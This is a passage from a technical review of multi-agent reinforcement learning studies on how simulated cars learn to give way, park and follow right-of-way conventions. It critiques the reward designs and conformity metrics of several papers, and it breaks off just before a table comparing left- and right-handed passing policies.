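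The overlap may not account for all of it. What a car sees, such as its distance from a space, can also be a clue to what it doesn't see. If the other six cars are scattered at random and 4% of the road is closer to the space than the car is, the chance that at least one of the six is in that area is about 22%. If the car is twice as far away, the area is roughly four times as large and the chance rises to about 65%. The space is also fairly likely to be the nearer car's nearest free one, which is the only kind it can declare. A policy that tended to drop distant goals would therefore often give way to unseen rivals by accident.

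However, the rewards give cars little reason to use such clues. Outside (L,A), dropping a goal reduces a car's reward by 0.05 and avoids no give-way penalty on that step. Dropping it might save a wasted trip, but that was also true in the runs without a penalty, where cars kept their goals. If clues such as distance contributed to the leak, imprecise learning is the more likely explanation. Neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so cars that learn to drop a goal when a tracked rival is slightly nearer may also do so when it is slightly farther away. More frequent penalties could strengthen this habit, which may be how Tanner's point about practice applies.

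The overlap is easy to check by scoring only the steps in (G⁺,S) that are outside (L,A). If conformity on those steps is near zero, the leak results from how the contexts were defined. If it isn't, the next step would be to test how well the cars' observations predict the presence of an unseen rival. If they predict it no better than chance, the cars cannot be responding to clues and must be dropping goals more often in general.

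### The missing baseline

In the runs with no penalty, cars did not drop contested goals. The penalty may have taught them to give way, or it may only have made them drop goals more often in general, which would look like conformity in every context. Distinguishing the two requires comparing steps on which the rule applies with steps on which it does not, at the same penalty, and Tanner reports no rate for the second group.

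This example uses three invented policies trained with the same penalty under (G,G,A). Over 1,000 episodes, each policy has a goal for 30,000 steps, and the rule applies on 10,000 of those steps.

| Policy | Goals dropped when the rule applies | Goals dropped at other times | Conformity to (G,A) | Rate at other times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 2,000 | 200 | 20% | 1% |
| Partly selective | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 10% |
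| Indiscriminate | 2,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 20% |

All three policies have the same conformity and look equally good compared with a run with no penalty and no conformity, but only the first has learned much about when to give way. The indiscriminate policy has learned nothing about this, since it drops a goal just as often whether or not a rival is nearer.

Tanner's results rule out a policy that drops goals at the same rate everywhere, because it would score the same in all four contexts, and under (G,G,A) the scores differed. In the table, such a policy also incurs an average of 0.30 per episode in penalties for dropped goals, against 0.11 for the selective policy, so training should favour the selective policy if the network can tell the situations apart. A smaller general rise in dropped goals could still account for part of each score, and it would make the most difference where conformity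 was low.

The missing rate could be calculated without training the cars again if the logs survive. Besides the counts for each context, Tanner's program recorded the total number of dropped goals. It also recorded the number of episodes, their average length and the average share of steps on which cars had a goal, from which one can estimate the total number of steps with a goal. The rate outside a context C is then

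(D − D_C) / (H − N_C),

where D is the number of dropped goals, H is the number of steps with a goal, and D_C and N_C are the parts of those totals that fall within C.

Even this comparison could be misleading, because cars in a give-way context are usually farther from their goals than cars outside one. The farther a car is from its goal, the more likely it is that another car is nearer. If cars are less committed to distant goals for other reasons, the two rates will differ even if no car gives way. Comparing steps at similar distances from the goal would remove most of this problem.

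### Driving towards a space without declaring it

Tanner measured competition in four ways. The first is the share of steps that cars spend exploring. The second is how often cars move towards a space, calculated separately for cars with a declared goal and for exploring cars. An exploring car's nearest free space is treated as its goal. The third and fourth are the number of goals a car drops per episode and the number it loses automatically.

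An exploring car that keeps driving towards the nearest space is pursuing a goal without communicating it. Tanner calls this selfish, because other cars that track it see only that it is exploring. In the competition experiment, this behaviour became more common as the charge for dropping a goal rose. (Tanner says the trend starts at a charge of about 0.8, which must be a mistake, because the highest value tested was 0.3.) With a higher charge, cars put off declaring a goal until they were likely to get it, and they lost fewer goals to other cars. Tanner had thought they might instead pursue their declared goals more stubbornly.

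As the give-way penalty rose under (G,G,A), cars became more selfish in the same sense. Tanner concludes that collaboration does not arise in these models without selfishness. The study's abstract makes a stronger claim, describing a form of collaboration that "cannot arise without competition".

The reward design suggests a simpler connection, though this is an inference that Tanner did not test. Driving undeclared avoids the give-way penalty but reduces an agent's reward by 0.00275 per step, counting the exploration penalty and the lost reward for approaching a goal. The agent therefore earns more by driving undeclared whenever the expected give-way penalty is larger than that.

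| Penalty per step | Share of steps with a nearer rival above which driving undeclared costs less |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27.5% |
| 0.05 | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% |

With seven cars in one car park, some other car is plausibly nearer to the space on more than 1.4% of steps, so at the highest penalty a car does better to hide its goal for most of the approach than to declare it early. The competition experiment is consistent with this, since cars there also declared their goals later when declaring could bring a larger penalty.

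The any-goal rule gives undeclared cars a further advantage. An exploring car does not have to give way to anyone, but it still counts as a rival to others. If it is nearer to a space than a car that has declared that space, the declared car is penalised. Under a same-goal rule, an exploring car is also exempt, but it does not cause other cars to be penalised.

This avoidance can raise conformity while reducing the amount of giving way. Suppose that at a low penalty, cars approach a contested space 1,000 times, always with a declared goal. They spend 4,000 steps in the give-way context and drop their goals 400 times, so conformity is 10%. At a high penalty, they again approach 1,000 times, but in 900 cases they keep their goals undeclared and carry on without giving way. In the other 100 cases, they declare the space as their goal and drop it after an average of two steps. Conformity rises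 to 50% (100 drops in 200 steps), even though cars give way only a quarter as often.

In this example, training has changed both which situations are counted and how cars behave in them. A report of the conformity score should therefore include the number of steps in each context and the number of contested approaches, declared or not.

The share of exploring steps could also rise because cars give way more often, since a car that gives way goes back to exploring. To separate this from avoidance, one could count the exploring steps before a car declares its first goal separately from those after it has dropped one. Avoidance should mainly increase the steps before the first goal. A car that had really given way should also stay away from the contested space, at least until its rival has parked or gone elsewhere, while a car avoiding the penalty would keep driving towards it.

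A more direct test would extend the penalty to exploring cars that drive towards their nearest free space when a rival is nearer to it. If undeclared driving then became less common while conformity stayed high, Tanner's "cannot" would be wrong, and the selfishness would come from tying the rule to declarations. If cars stopped giving way altogether, or found another way to compete, that would support Tanner's view that the two behaviours go together.

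### Did giving way help anyone?

The experiment shows that independent learners can learn to give up a space in response to individual penalties, with no shared reward and no instructions from other cars. It gives much less evidence about whether this cooperation makes the group better off. Tanner reports no parking rates, crash rates or parking times for the give-way runs. Without the rule, 99.5% of episodes already ended in successful parking, so the rule could hardly have improved the success rate. Any benefit would have to come mainly from shorter trips or less congestion, which were Tanner's original reasons for the rule.

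It would help to measure the average time that all seven cars take to park at each penalty. It would also help to compare how quickly the nearer car parks when its rival gives way with how quickly it parks in similar encounters when the rival holds on. A high conformity score could go together with longer trips for everyone, perhaps especially under the any-goal schemes, because they require cars to give up spaces that nobody else wants.

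Tanner also did not test whether cars would keep giving way without the penalty. In the crossing game, a penalty can establish a rule that drivers then follow for their own benefit, because breaking it leads to a crash. The car park offers no comparable incentive. If training continued without the penalty, a car that held on to a contested goal would avoid the 0.05 deduction, and the environment would cancel the goal without one if the rival parked first. Unless holding on caused enough crashes to outweigh this advantage, the rule would probably fade, remaining a norm that depends on its sanction rather than becoming a convention.

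### Other algorithms and later work

Tanner proposes several follow-ups, including adding other cars' direction to the context definitions and using deep learning to discover new contexts. The most ambitious is to test whether agents trained with other algorithms, such as MAPPO and MA-POCA, learn to give way without a penalty.

MAPPO, or multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, is closely related to IPPO. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes agents that still act on their own observations, while a central critic uses the full state and every agent's actions during training. In the car park, such a critic could take account of rivals that a car cannot see, but it would not reward the car for helping them. If each car kept its own reward, a better critic might only estimate more accurately that a car loses 0.05 in reward by giving up a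 space.

In *Safe and Efficient Manoeuvring for Emergency Vehicles in Autonomous Traffic*, Parada, Candela and colleagues (2022) used MAPPO to train ordinary cars and an emergency vehicle on a congested road. With a shared reward and shared networks, the cars moved aside, and the emergency vehicle's average speed was 15% higher. When each vehicle had its own reward and networks, the cars did not move aside. Because the reward and the networks changed together, the comparison doesn't show which one was responsible, but it suggests that MAPPO alone is not enough to make cars give way.

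MA-POCA addresses a different problem. An agent may help its group but finish its episode before the benefit arrives, so it never learns from the result. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this "posthumous credit assignment" and introduces MA-POCA for groups whose members can finish early or join partway through. MA-POCA performed significantly better than PPO on such tasks. Tanner's cars also finish at different times, and Tanner's software already includes the algorithm. If the whole group shared a reward, a car could benefit from giving a space to a rival that would park sooner.

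But in that case the experimenter would have changed both what the cars are rewarded for and how they learn. Training IPPO with a shared reward, and MAPPO with separate ones, would help distinguish the two effects. The experimenter would also need to consider the penalty for dropping a goal, since it discourages giving way under any algorithm.

No published study appears to have repeated the car-park experiment with either algorithm. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite Tanner's work in *CoPark* and train parking cars by self-play with a version of PPO. The cars pause for one another or reverse out of the way. They get no reward specifically for yielding, but they lose reward for closing in on other cars. Each car is assigned its own space, so two cars may need the same stretch of road but never the same parking space.

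## Cars trained only to arrive quickly and not crash

Tanner's cars risked little by holding on to a contested parking space, and they gave way only when the environment punished them for not doing so. At a junction, two cars may crash if neither gives way, and in the crossing game that risk is enough to sustain a give-way rule once both drivers follow one. Several groups have tested whether learning cars find such a rule themselves when they are rewarded for arriving and penalized for crashing, but not penalized for failing to give way.

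### Road rules from two simple rewards

*Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) reported the first clear result of this kind with deep learning. Each car gets +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting another car or leaving the road, either of which ends its run. When two cars collide, both lose the same amount, regardless of which was to blame. A car also loses a little for jerky driving, and a little at every step in proportion to its remaining distance. A car that stood at its starting point for a whole run would lose about 1 from this distance penalty, as much as in a crash, so the cars cannot avoid penalties by all waiting.

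The cars sense their surroundings with a simulated LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest object along each of a set of rays up to 50 metres long. Each car receives the readings from the last five time steps, so it can judge how fast others are moving. To make perception imperfect, Pal and colleagues blanked out a random share of the rays at every step.

All the cars use the same policy. During training, a central critic receives every car's observations, and the stated aim is to maximise the sum of all the cars' returns. Tanner's cars had neither a central critic nor a shared aim. In the crossing game, the joint payoff is the same whichever driver goes first, so drivers who share an aim still have to coordinate but have no reason to compete over who goes first. The study is therefore good evidence that penalties for crashing can lead cars to adopt road rules, but weaker evidence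 about drivers who each want to go first.

### Crowded roads and poor sensors

In the traffic-light experiment, cars drove straight across a four-way junction and controlled only their acceleration. Each car received the state of its light as one of three numbers, but no reward depended on it. A lone car did not need the lights and did not follow them. Cars ran fewer red lights when they trained in heavier traffic or had noisier sensors. A car with a clear view can spot a gap and cross safely on red. Sensor noise makes gaps harder to spot but did not affect the light reading, so a car with a poor view does better to rely on the light.

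The three numbers had no fixed meaning. Pal and colleagues watched each trained policy and then decided which number to call red, which yellow and which green. They did this separately for each policy, which suggests that different runs could settle on different codes, as expected of an arbitrary convention. Choosing the labels that best fitted what the cars already did also biases the measurement slightly in the cars' favour.

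In the lane experiment, the cars chose their path as well as their speed. When there were few cars, they circled through the junction as if it were a roundabout, but with more cars they kept to two lanes on one side of the road. Blanking out 25% or 50% of the LiDAR rays made them keep to lanes more consistently, but at 75% the training converged poorly. Eight cars with perfect sensors also formed two lanes on the right, so the noise was not essential.

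Pal and colleagues also calculated the gap that a following car needs to slow to the speed of the car ahead. Their cars kept at least this distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in recorded traffic, so the trained cars were too close about three and a half times as often as the human drivers.

### First come, first served

Designers supply the traffic light that settles which car waits. To see whether the cars had an order of their own, Pal and colleagues tested for first come, first served, a rule that a car breaks if it reaches the junction after another car but leaves before it. (The printed inequality reverses the arrival times, so it counts the car that lost its place as the violator.) Conformity rose during training and ended at 85.25 ± 8.9%. The error bars on the graph extend half a standard deviation each way. If the 8.9 follows the same convention, the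 standard deviation is nearly 18 percentage points.

The paper gives the figure as a percentage "of time", without specifying what was counted. Suppose four cars arrive one after another and the last to arrive leaves first. Counting cars gives 75% conformity, because one of the four broke the rule. Counting pairs gives 50%, because three of the six pairs left in the wrong order. Using the inequality as printed gives 25%, because the three cars that lost their places are counted as breaking the rule.

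The test also has no baseline for cars that ignore one another. Suppose each car takes either 4 or 6 seconds to cross, with equal probability, and never brakes. A car that arrives 3 seconds after another will always leave second. A car that arrives 1 second after another will leave first only if it is fast and the other is slow, which happens a quarter of the time. If half the pairs arrive 3 seconds apart and half arrive 1 second apart, conformity would be 87.5% even though no car gives way. Counting only pairs that would have collided at constant speed would avoid this problem.

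The junction also had traffic lights. If one car stops at red and a later one crosses on green, the two leave in the wrong order even though both obeyed the lights. Some of the missing 15% may therefore be cars that were correctly following a different rule.

Pal and colleagues chose this rule because serving equal tasks in order of arrival minimises the average wait, but other orders often do just as well. If two cars are waiting for a third to clear the junction, and both need the same time to cross, swapping them lengthens one wait by as much as it shortens the other. The order affects the total wait only when the first car finds the junction free, and a car trying to arrive quickly would go then anyway. The rewards therefore give the cars less reason to respect a queue than the argument implies.

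This measurement comes from a single junction, which Pal and colleagues took from nuScenes, a collection of real driving data. They did not report how conformity there varied with crowding or sensor noise. Their findings on lights and lanes may or may not apply to right of way.

### Yielding on the streets of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested yielding more directly. They followed the approach of Gigaflow, a 2025 system that learned to drive entirely through self-play, and trained on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. Each episode puts 32 vehicles into an area 200 metres square, all with the same policy. A vehicle gets 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches on its route. If it hits another vehicle at a speed of v metres per second, it loses

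C(1 + 0.1v),

where C is a number between 0 and 1 that the simulation draws at random for each vehicle. A vehicle knows its own C but not anyone else's. Smaller terms reward it for keeping to its lane and moving along the road, and penalise harsh acceleration.

Vehicles are also penalized for crossing a red light, but not a stop line. The map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu, and the researchers wanted vehicles to stop at these lines only for other traffic. Vehicles could therefore learn to give way there only from the crash penalty.

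For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set C to its maximum. They built 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. There were no collisions, but the side-road car gave way in only 41% of cases, and the main-road car gave way in the rest. With 63 scenarios, 41% is not clearly different from 50%.

But the cars were not choosing at random. When the researchers hid the stop lines and reran the scenarios, the yielding changed in only one. Something else in the scene must have determined which car waited, perhaps the cars' speeds, the angle of the roads or which car was on the right. Sisask and colleagues do not identify it, but the same 63 encounters could be scored against a rule based on each of these factors, and the cars might conform closely to one that nobody had thought to test.

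The researchers also drove the policy through CARLA, a simulator with standard tests that count every failure to stop at a stop sign. They watched recordings of 117 such violations:

| What happened | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| There was no other vehicle to give way to | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car drove on and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

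Counting every violation as a failure to give way would exaggerate the problem about sevenfold. The sample cannot show how often the cars gave way overall, because it leaves out the encounters in which they stopped correctly.

The car did less well with pedestrians. In 64 scenarios with someone waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped 39% of the time. When the researchers made the same pedestrians walk across, the car stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%. The rate would be 14% if only stopping counted.

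The training probably explains why the cars treated waiting and walking pedestrians differently. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths whatever the cars did, so no car could learn that stopping allows somebody to cross. Ignoring a pedestrian on the road risked a crash penalty, but ignoring one on the kerb did so only if they might step out.

The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations. About 84% arose because CARLA defines the offence differently from the training simulator. In the rest, the car swung into the oncoming lane to get around the red stop line, which covers only the lane entering the junction. These cars avoided the red-light penalty without following the rule, as Tanner's cars did when they drove towards a space without declaring it.

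### When a crash penalty is enough

In each of the 63 encounters at the stop lines, one of the cars gave way, although there was no penalty for failing to do so. The rewards could explain the difference from Tanner's car park, because a Tartu car that refused to give way risked a crash, not just the loss of a parking space.

A crash penalty deters only drivers for whom it is large. A vehicle with C = 0.05 loses 0.1 for a collision at 10 metres per second, less than half of what it earns at the next waypoint. In the last tenth of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with C below 0.1, and 8% involved two. If the values of C are evenly spread, 19% of pairs include at least one such vehicle. These figures can be used to estimate the collision risk for each kind of pair.

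| Vehicles in the pair with C below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collision risk compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 1 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 3.6 times |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 12.7 times |

Sisask and colleagues found that when one vehicle had a low value, the other's value made little difference, so a careful driver apparently cannot make up for a careless one.

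An agent that can rely on others to give way may not learn to do so itself, even if collisions are heavily penalized. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same point and can only change speed. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some with every change of speed. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they collide, the car ends on −100 and the pedestrian on −150.

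Ignoring the penalty for changing speed and dividing by 50 gives the crossing game payoffs of 2 for going first, 1 for yielding, and −2 or −3 for a crash. The car therefore does better by going if the pedestrian yields more than 60% of the time, while the pedestrian does better by going if the car yields more than two thirds of the time. An aggressive agent does well against cautious partners until they learn to stop yielding.

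Yang and colleagues trained two agents against partners that could not learn, drawn from a fixed pool of policies that imitated either human players or language models. One agent received only rewards related to its own score, including a penalty for a high predicted chance of collision. The other also lost reward when it remained unclear who would go first, and when both players pushed ahead or both held back, which are the two bad outcomes of the crossing game. These extra penalties do not specify who should go first.

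The estimated probability of a collision stayed at around 0.15 with the task reward alone and fell to about 0.05 with the extra terms. In matches against other policies, the agent with only the task reward had a fairly high individual score but a notably lower joint score. When it drove the car against one aggressive opponent, both players scored close to zero. The agent with the extra terms had the highest individual and joint scores of the ten policies in the tournament.

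Yang and colleagues conclude that optimising for the task alone does not produce socially compatible behaviour. Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because the second agent's reward also put twice the weight on predicted collisions and increased when the other player's prospects improved. Either change could have reduced collisions without any concern for norms. Training a third agent with the task reward and the doubled weight would show how much of the improvement came from caution. Training two task-reward agents against each other would also be useful, since aggression earns less reward against a partner that can learn to be aggressive too.

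The study does confirm that the agents need something to tell them apart. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues paired each policy derived from a language model with an exact copy of itself. The copies scored much better if the model had been instructed to consider which side had the advantage, for example in speed or distance. Without that instruction, identical players had trouble taking opposite roles, as in the crossing game.

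### Meeting drivers who learned elsewhere

Cars that train together may settle on a rule that other drivers do not share. In a traffic game described in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), 20 training runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right.

The stop-line result shows what could happen when a car from Tartu meets a person. Suppose the person always respects the stop line, while the learned rule agrees with it in 41% of encounters, and each is equally often on the main road. In the other 59%, both drivers expect to go or both expect to wait, with equal frequency. In the crossing game with a crash cost of 7, the average payoff would be

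0.41 × 1.5 + 0.295 × (−7) + 0.295 × 0 ≈ −1.45,

compared with 1.5 when two copies meet. Real drivers would avoid many of these crashes by braking, but they could not rely on the car to do what they expected.

In the CARLA tests, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while one of the simulator's scripted cars was approaching. Both cars braked, and neither did anything to resolve the standoff. This was one of two causes of the blockages that Sisask and colleagues saw in 17% of scenarios.

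Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured how well self-play policies cope with unfamiliar traffic. They trained cars for 100 billion steps, summed over all agents, and tested them during training in 1,000 highly interactive scenes. Among copies of itself, the trained car caused almost no collisions. It caused roughly ten times as many among cars that followed a standard rule-based model, which keeps to its lane and adjusts its speed to the car in front. Further training brought no steady improvement. The collision rate was highest when the surrounding cars replayed recorded human journeys.

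The benchmark's overall score, which also counts comfort and lane-keeping, fell 35%, from 59.5 among copies to 38.8 among replayed humans. This drop is weak evidence of a problem specific to self-play, because two rule-based planners that had not learned from any traffic lost 29% and 41% between the same settings. Replayed humans never react, so they are hard for any planner to drive among. The collision results are better evidence of such a problem.

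Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to reduce the problem with a small amount of human driving data. A car in their simulator gets +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The researchers trained one policy by self-play alone. For another, they first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving (200 nine-second clips), then ran the same self-play with an added penalty whenever the policy's action probabilities moved away from the imitator's.

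The table compares the two policies on 10,000 new scenes. "At fault" means the other vehicle was in front of the car and the car was moving towards it.

| Measure | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions among copies | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| At-fault collisions with replayed human traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions with replayed human traffic | 2.7% | 2.0% |
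| Leaving the road in replayed human traffic | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Average error along the route, compared with the human driver | 13.33 m | 5.56 m |
| Average error to the side | 2.39 m | 1.27 m |

The policy trained by self-play alone drove hurriedly, with episodes averaging 38 steps, compared with 64 for policies that used human data. Its crashes were also more violent. In 23.3% of its at-fault collisions, the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for a policy that used human data.

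The reward helps to explain why the cars hurry. A car gains 1 for arriving and loses 1 for crashing. It gets no bonus for speed, but each step of delay reduces the value of a later reward by 1%, so arriving after 38 steps is worth about 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps about 0.53. If a crash would happen at about the time the car would otherwise have arrived, the car could take up to an 11% risk of crashing to save those 26 steps without lowering its expected return. A crash penalty equal to the arrival reward therefore leaves plenty of room for dangerous driving.

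It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from giving way. From watching videos, Cornelisse and colleagues report that the cars trained with human data yielded at intersections, kept larger gaps and avoided cutting in, but they do not count how often the cars yielded. The at-fault measure does not depend on who had right of way. If a car pulls out in front of another that has right of way and is struck from the side, the car that struck it is counted as at fault. Since most of the position error was along the route, some of the benefit may have come from driving at a more human speed.

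Cars that trained only among replayed humans also did worse with unfamiliar partners. They caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed human traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. In training, they had never met a car that reacted to them. Even with human data, cars still had trouble in difficult encounters. In the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed, the policy that used 30 minutes of human driving had an at-fault rate of 2.6%, against 4.9% for self-play alone.

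Neither set of tests involved a live driver. Replayed traffic can show whether a car can give way to people who will not give way to it, but not whether people would understand what the car was about to do or learn to take advantage of a car that always stopped.

Varying the partners during training is another way to prepare a car for road users it has not trained with. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's randomised rewards with narrowing the gap, though the training took ten days and 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with their own rewards and ways of moving. On 80 difficult planning scenes, the resulting driver scored 67.50, while one trained only with cars and scripted pedestrians scored 54.19. Training with more varied road users seems to produce a more adaptable driver,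 but it does not teach the driver which priority rule people follow. Chang, Wu and colleagues warn that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge from self-play if the simulator and the rewards do not include them.

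## Priority to the right taught by unequal penalties

When both drivers are penalized about equally for a crash, they have a reason to avoid it but no reason to prefer one order of priority to another. The Tartu cars, for example, avoided collisions at the stop lines but often went in the wrong order. A designer who wants a particular rule can give a larger penalty to the driver who should have waited. Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues (2021) did this to teach priority to the right in *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then tested whether the cars followed it.

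### The rule and what the cars see

The cars drive through three simulated intersections, which have three entry lanes (easy), four (medium) and eight (hard). At most one car starts from each lane in an episode. Each car gets a random path and a random sign, which may be stop, yield or none. A car without a sign has priority over cars that have one. If two cars whose paths may cross have the same sign or no sign, the car coming from the right goes first.

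When four cars reach a crossroads together and none faces a sign, each has another on its right, so priority to the right requires all four to wait. Capasso and colleagues avoided this deadlock, the best-known gap in the rule, by never giving every lane the same sign.

Each car receives four greyscale images of the 50-by-50-metre area around it, showing the road, its own path, its sign and the vehicles nearby. The simulator works out which vehicles have priority and colours them black if the observing car must let them through, or white if they should wait for it. The network also receives the car's current and target speeds, and it gets each image as a series of four frames so that it can detect movement.

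A car in this experiment has to recognise when its path will conflict with a black car's and slow down in time, but it doesn't have to compare signs or work out which vehicle is on its right. Capasso and colleagues describe this as learning the right-of-way rule, though they also say that the image of nearby vehicles includes their priority. On a real car, they expect the perception system and detailed maps to supply that information, so some other program would have to apply the traffic code. Swapping the two colours in a trained car's view would show how far it relies on them. If it relies on them completely, it should start giving way to cars on its left.

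### A larger loss for the car that should wait

All the cars use copies of one network, and each learns from its own reward. The network controls acceleration and steering, with a separate reward for each. The acceleration reward is the one that matters for giving way:

| Event | Acceleration reward |
|---|---|
| Crossing safely | +1 |
| Crashing into a car with priority | −1 |
| Any other crash | −0.5 |
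| Running out of time | −1 |
| Each step of driving | up to +0.005, in proportion to speed |

When a car that should have waited hits one with priority, its reward falls by 1 and the other car's falls by 0.5. The extra 0.5 is a sanction because only the car that broke the rule loses it, but it applies only if the breach ends in a crash. A car that pushes in front of another and forces it to brake loses nothing, whereas Tanner's parking cars lost reward on every step that they ignored the rule.

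The car that should yield has twice the crash penalty, but the same crash risk lowers its expected reward by only a third more than the other car's. In a crash, either car also loses the 1 it would have received for crossing, so the total loss is 2 for the car without priority and 1.5 for the car with it. Each percentage point of crash risk therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.02 and 0.015 respectively. If waiting would reduce the present value of a safe crossing from 1 to 0.9, going first would be worthwhile up to a crash risk of 5% for the car without priority and 6.7% for the car with it.

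The cars also gain little by going first. A slower car collects the speed reward over more steps, so the total depends on how far it drives, not how fast. With ten steps a second and a target speed of 8 metres per second, a car earns 0.00625 per metre. Waiting only postpones this reward, unless the car runs out of time. The penalty for running out of time is as large as the one for hitting a car with priority, so a car cannot do well by waiting for everybody.

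Doubling one driver's crash penalty in the crossing game shows how unequal penalties can affect what drivers learn. Suppose the driver with priority loses 7 in a crash, the other loses 14, and each currently goes 15% of the time.

| Driver | Expected payoff from going | Expected payoff from yielding |
|---|---|---|
| With priority | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Without priority | −0.40 | 0.15 |

The driver with priority learns to go more often and the other learns to go less often, until they follow the intended rule. With equal crash penalties, both drivers' behavior would have shifted in the same direction. Unequal crash penalties make the intended rule easier to reach, but the opposite rule remains an equilibrium, which a large enough fine for every breach would prevent.

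Capasso and colleagues trained the cars with both coloured vehicles and unequal penalties, so their experiment does not separate the effects of the two. The colours alone might be enough to produce a convention, because they give two drivers opposite roles. Training several groups with the colours but equal crash penalties would test this. If some groups let black cars go first and others let white, the extra 0.5 penalty would be what determines which colour has priority.

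### Crashes and infractions

In ordinary traffic, where the cars started at different times, Capasso and colleagues found crash rates between 0.2% and 1.2%, depending on the intersection and the sign. Cars with stop signs were slower than cars without signs, by 5% at the easy intersection and 29% at the hard one. This difference is consistent with giving way, but Capasso and colleagues point out that these results do not prove the cars respect the rule.

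The car with priority may have prevented a crash by braking when another pushed in. A driver can also avoid crashes by being too cautious. Capasso and colleagues compared their network with a simple program that stops at the line and goes only when every approaching car is more than a set time away. They chose the threshold so that the program never crashed. In heavy traffic, the program often ran out of time before finding a gap, and the trained cars got across more often.

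It is also hard to tell from a recording of ordinary traffic whether a car yielded. A car that crosses ahead of one with priority may have failed to yield, or it may have arrived much earlier. Sisask and colleagues write that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line.

Capasso and colleagues dealt with this in a separate test that made the cars arrive together. Every car started at the same moment, with the same current and target speeds, but with a random path and sign. A car committed an infraction if it crossed before one with higher priority. An episode lasted until every car had finished, and it counted as free of infractions only if all of them had respected the rule. They ran 9,000 episodes at each intersection.

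| Intersection | Most cars in an episode | Crash rate with no sign / yield / stop | Test episodes without infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 0.2% / 0.5% / 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Medium | 4 | 0.5% / 0.9% / 0.8% | 99.0% |
| Hard | 8 | 0.3% / 0.9% / 1.2% | 86.3% |

The crash rates come from ordinary traffic and count each car's run separately, while the infraction test counts whole episodes. Even so, a higher infraction rate clearly did not come with more crashes. From the medium to the hard intersection, the share of episodes with an infraction rose from 1.0% to 13.7%, but cars without a sign crashed slightly less often and cars with a yield sign crashed equally often.

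These scores are good evidence that the cars followed the priorities they were shown. If they had settled each conflict by coin toss, at least half of the episodes with a conflict would have contained an infraction. An infraction rate of 1.5% would then require conflicts in no more than 3% of episodes, which is hard to believe when three cars reach a small junction together. Even the 13.7% rate at the hard intersection would require at least 72% of eight-car episodes to have no conflict.

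Capasso and colleagues attribute the lower score at the hard intersection to its larger spaces, which let cars risk the manoeuvre more often. This is plausible because the reward does not penalise going out of turn where there is room to do it safely. An episode with eight cars also has more opportunities for a car to break the rule, so the lower score does not show that individual cars were less obedient there.

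The score counts an infraction the same way whether the car with priority has to stop and loses its turn or never has to brake, as can happen at a wide intersection. The second kind of infraction is mostly technical. Recording how much each infraction slowed the car with priority would separate the two. The score also appears to omit crashes, which may be the clearest failures to give way, since Capasso and colleagues present the figures as shares of the episodes that ended successfully.

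Trained cars were also tested among recorded traffic from four real intersections, where more than 99% of 2,702 episodes ended successfully. The recorded drivers could not react, so the trained car always had the lowest priority, and the test could not show whether it would go first when entitled to.

### Teaching agents to pass on either side

Capasso and colleagues taught only priority to the right, so their results do not show whether priority to the left would have been equally easy to learn. An earlier experiment with walking-speed robots compared passing on the right with passing on the left. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) trained simulated agents to reach their goals quickly without hitting one another, and added a penalty for being on the wrong side of another agent. Unlike priority to the right, passing on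 the right does not require either agent to wait. It works because both agents make the same choice, to keep to their own right.

An agent loses reward when another agent is inside certain regions around it. Under the right-handed rules, this happens if an oncoming agent is 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right, since the two are then about to pass on the left. It also happens if the agent is catching up with a slower one just ahead and to its left, because it should overtake on the left. A third region covers crossing paths, where the condition on the agents' headings can hold for only one of the two, so only one loses reward, much as in Capasso's crashes.

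The regions do not have to be exact. Chen and colleagues reason that the penalty only needs to break the symmetry between two equally good solutions. When they made the regions 30% smaller, training took 1,250 episodes to converge instead of 700 but produced much the same behaviour. Larger regions could stop training from converging.

They trained a left-handed and a right-handed policy from the same initial network. In perfectly symmetrical encounters, each policy always chose its own side. The table compares versions of these policies built for up to four agents, and one trained without the penalty, in random encounters between two agents. Each figure is the preference for the right-handed rule, and the remainder is the preference for the left-handed rule.

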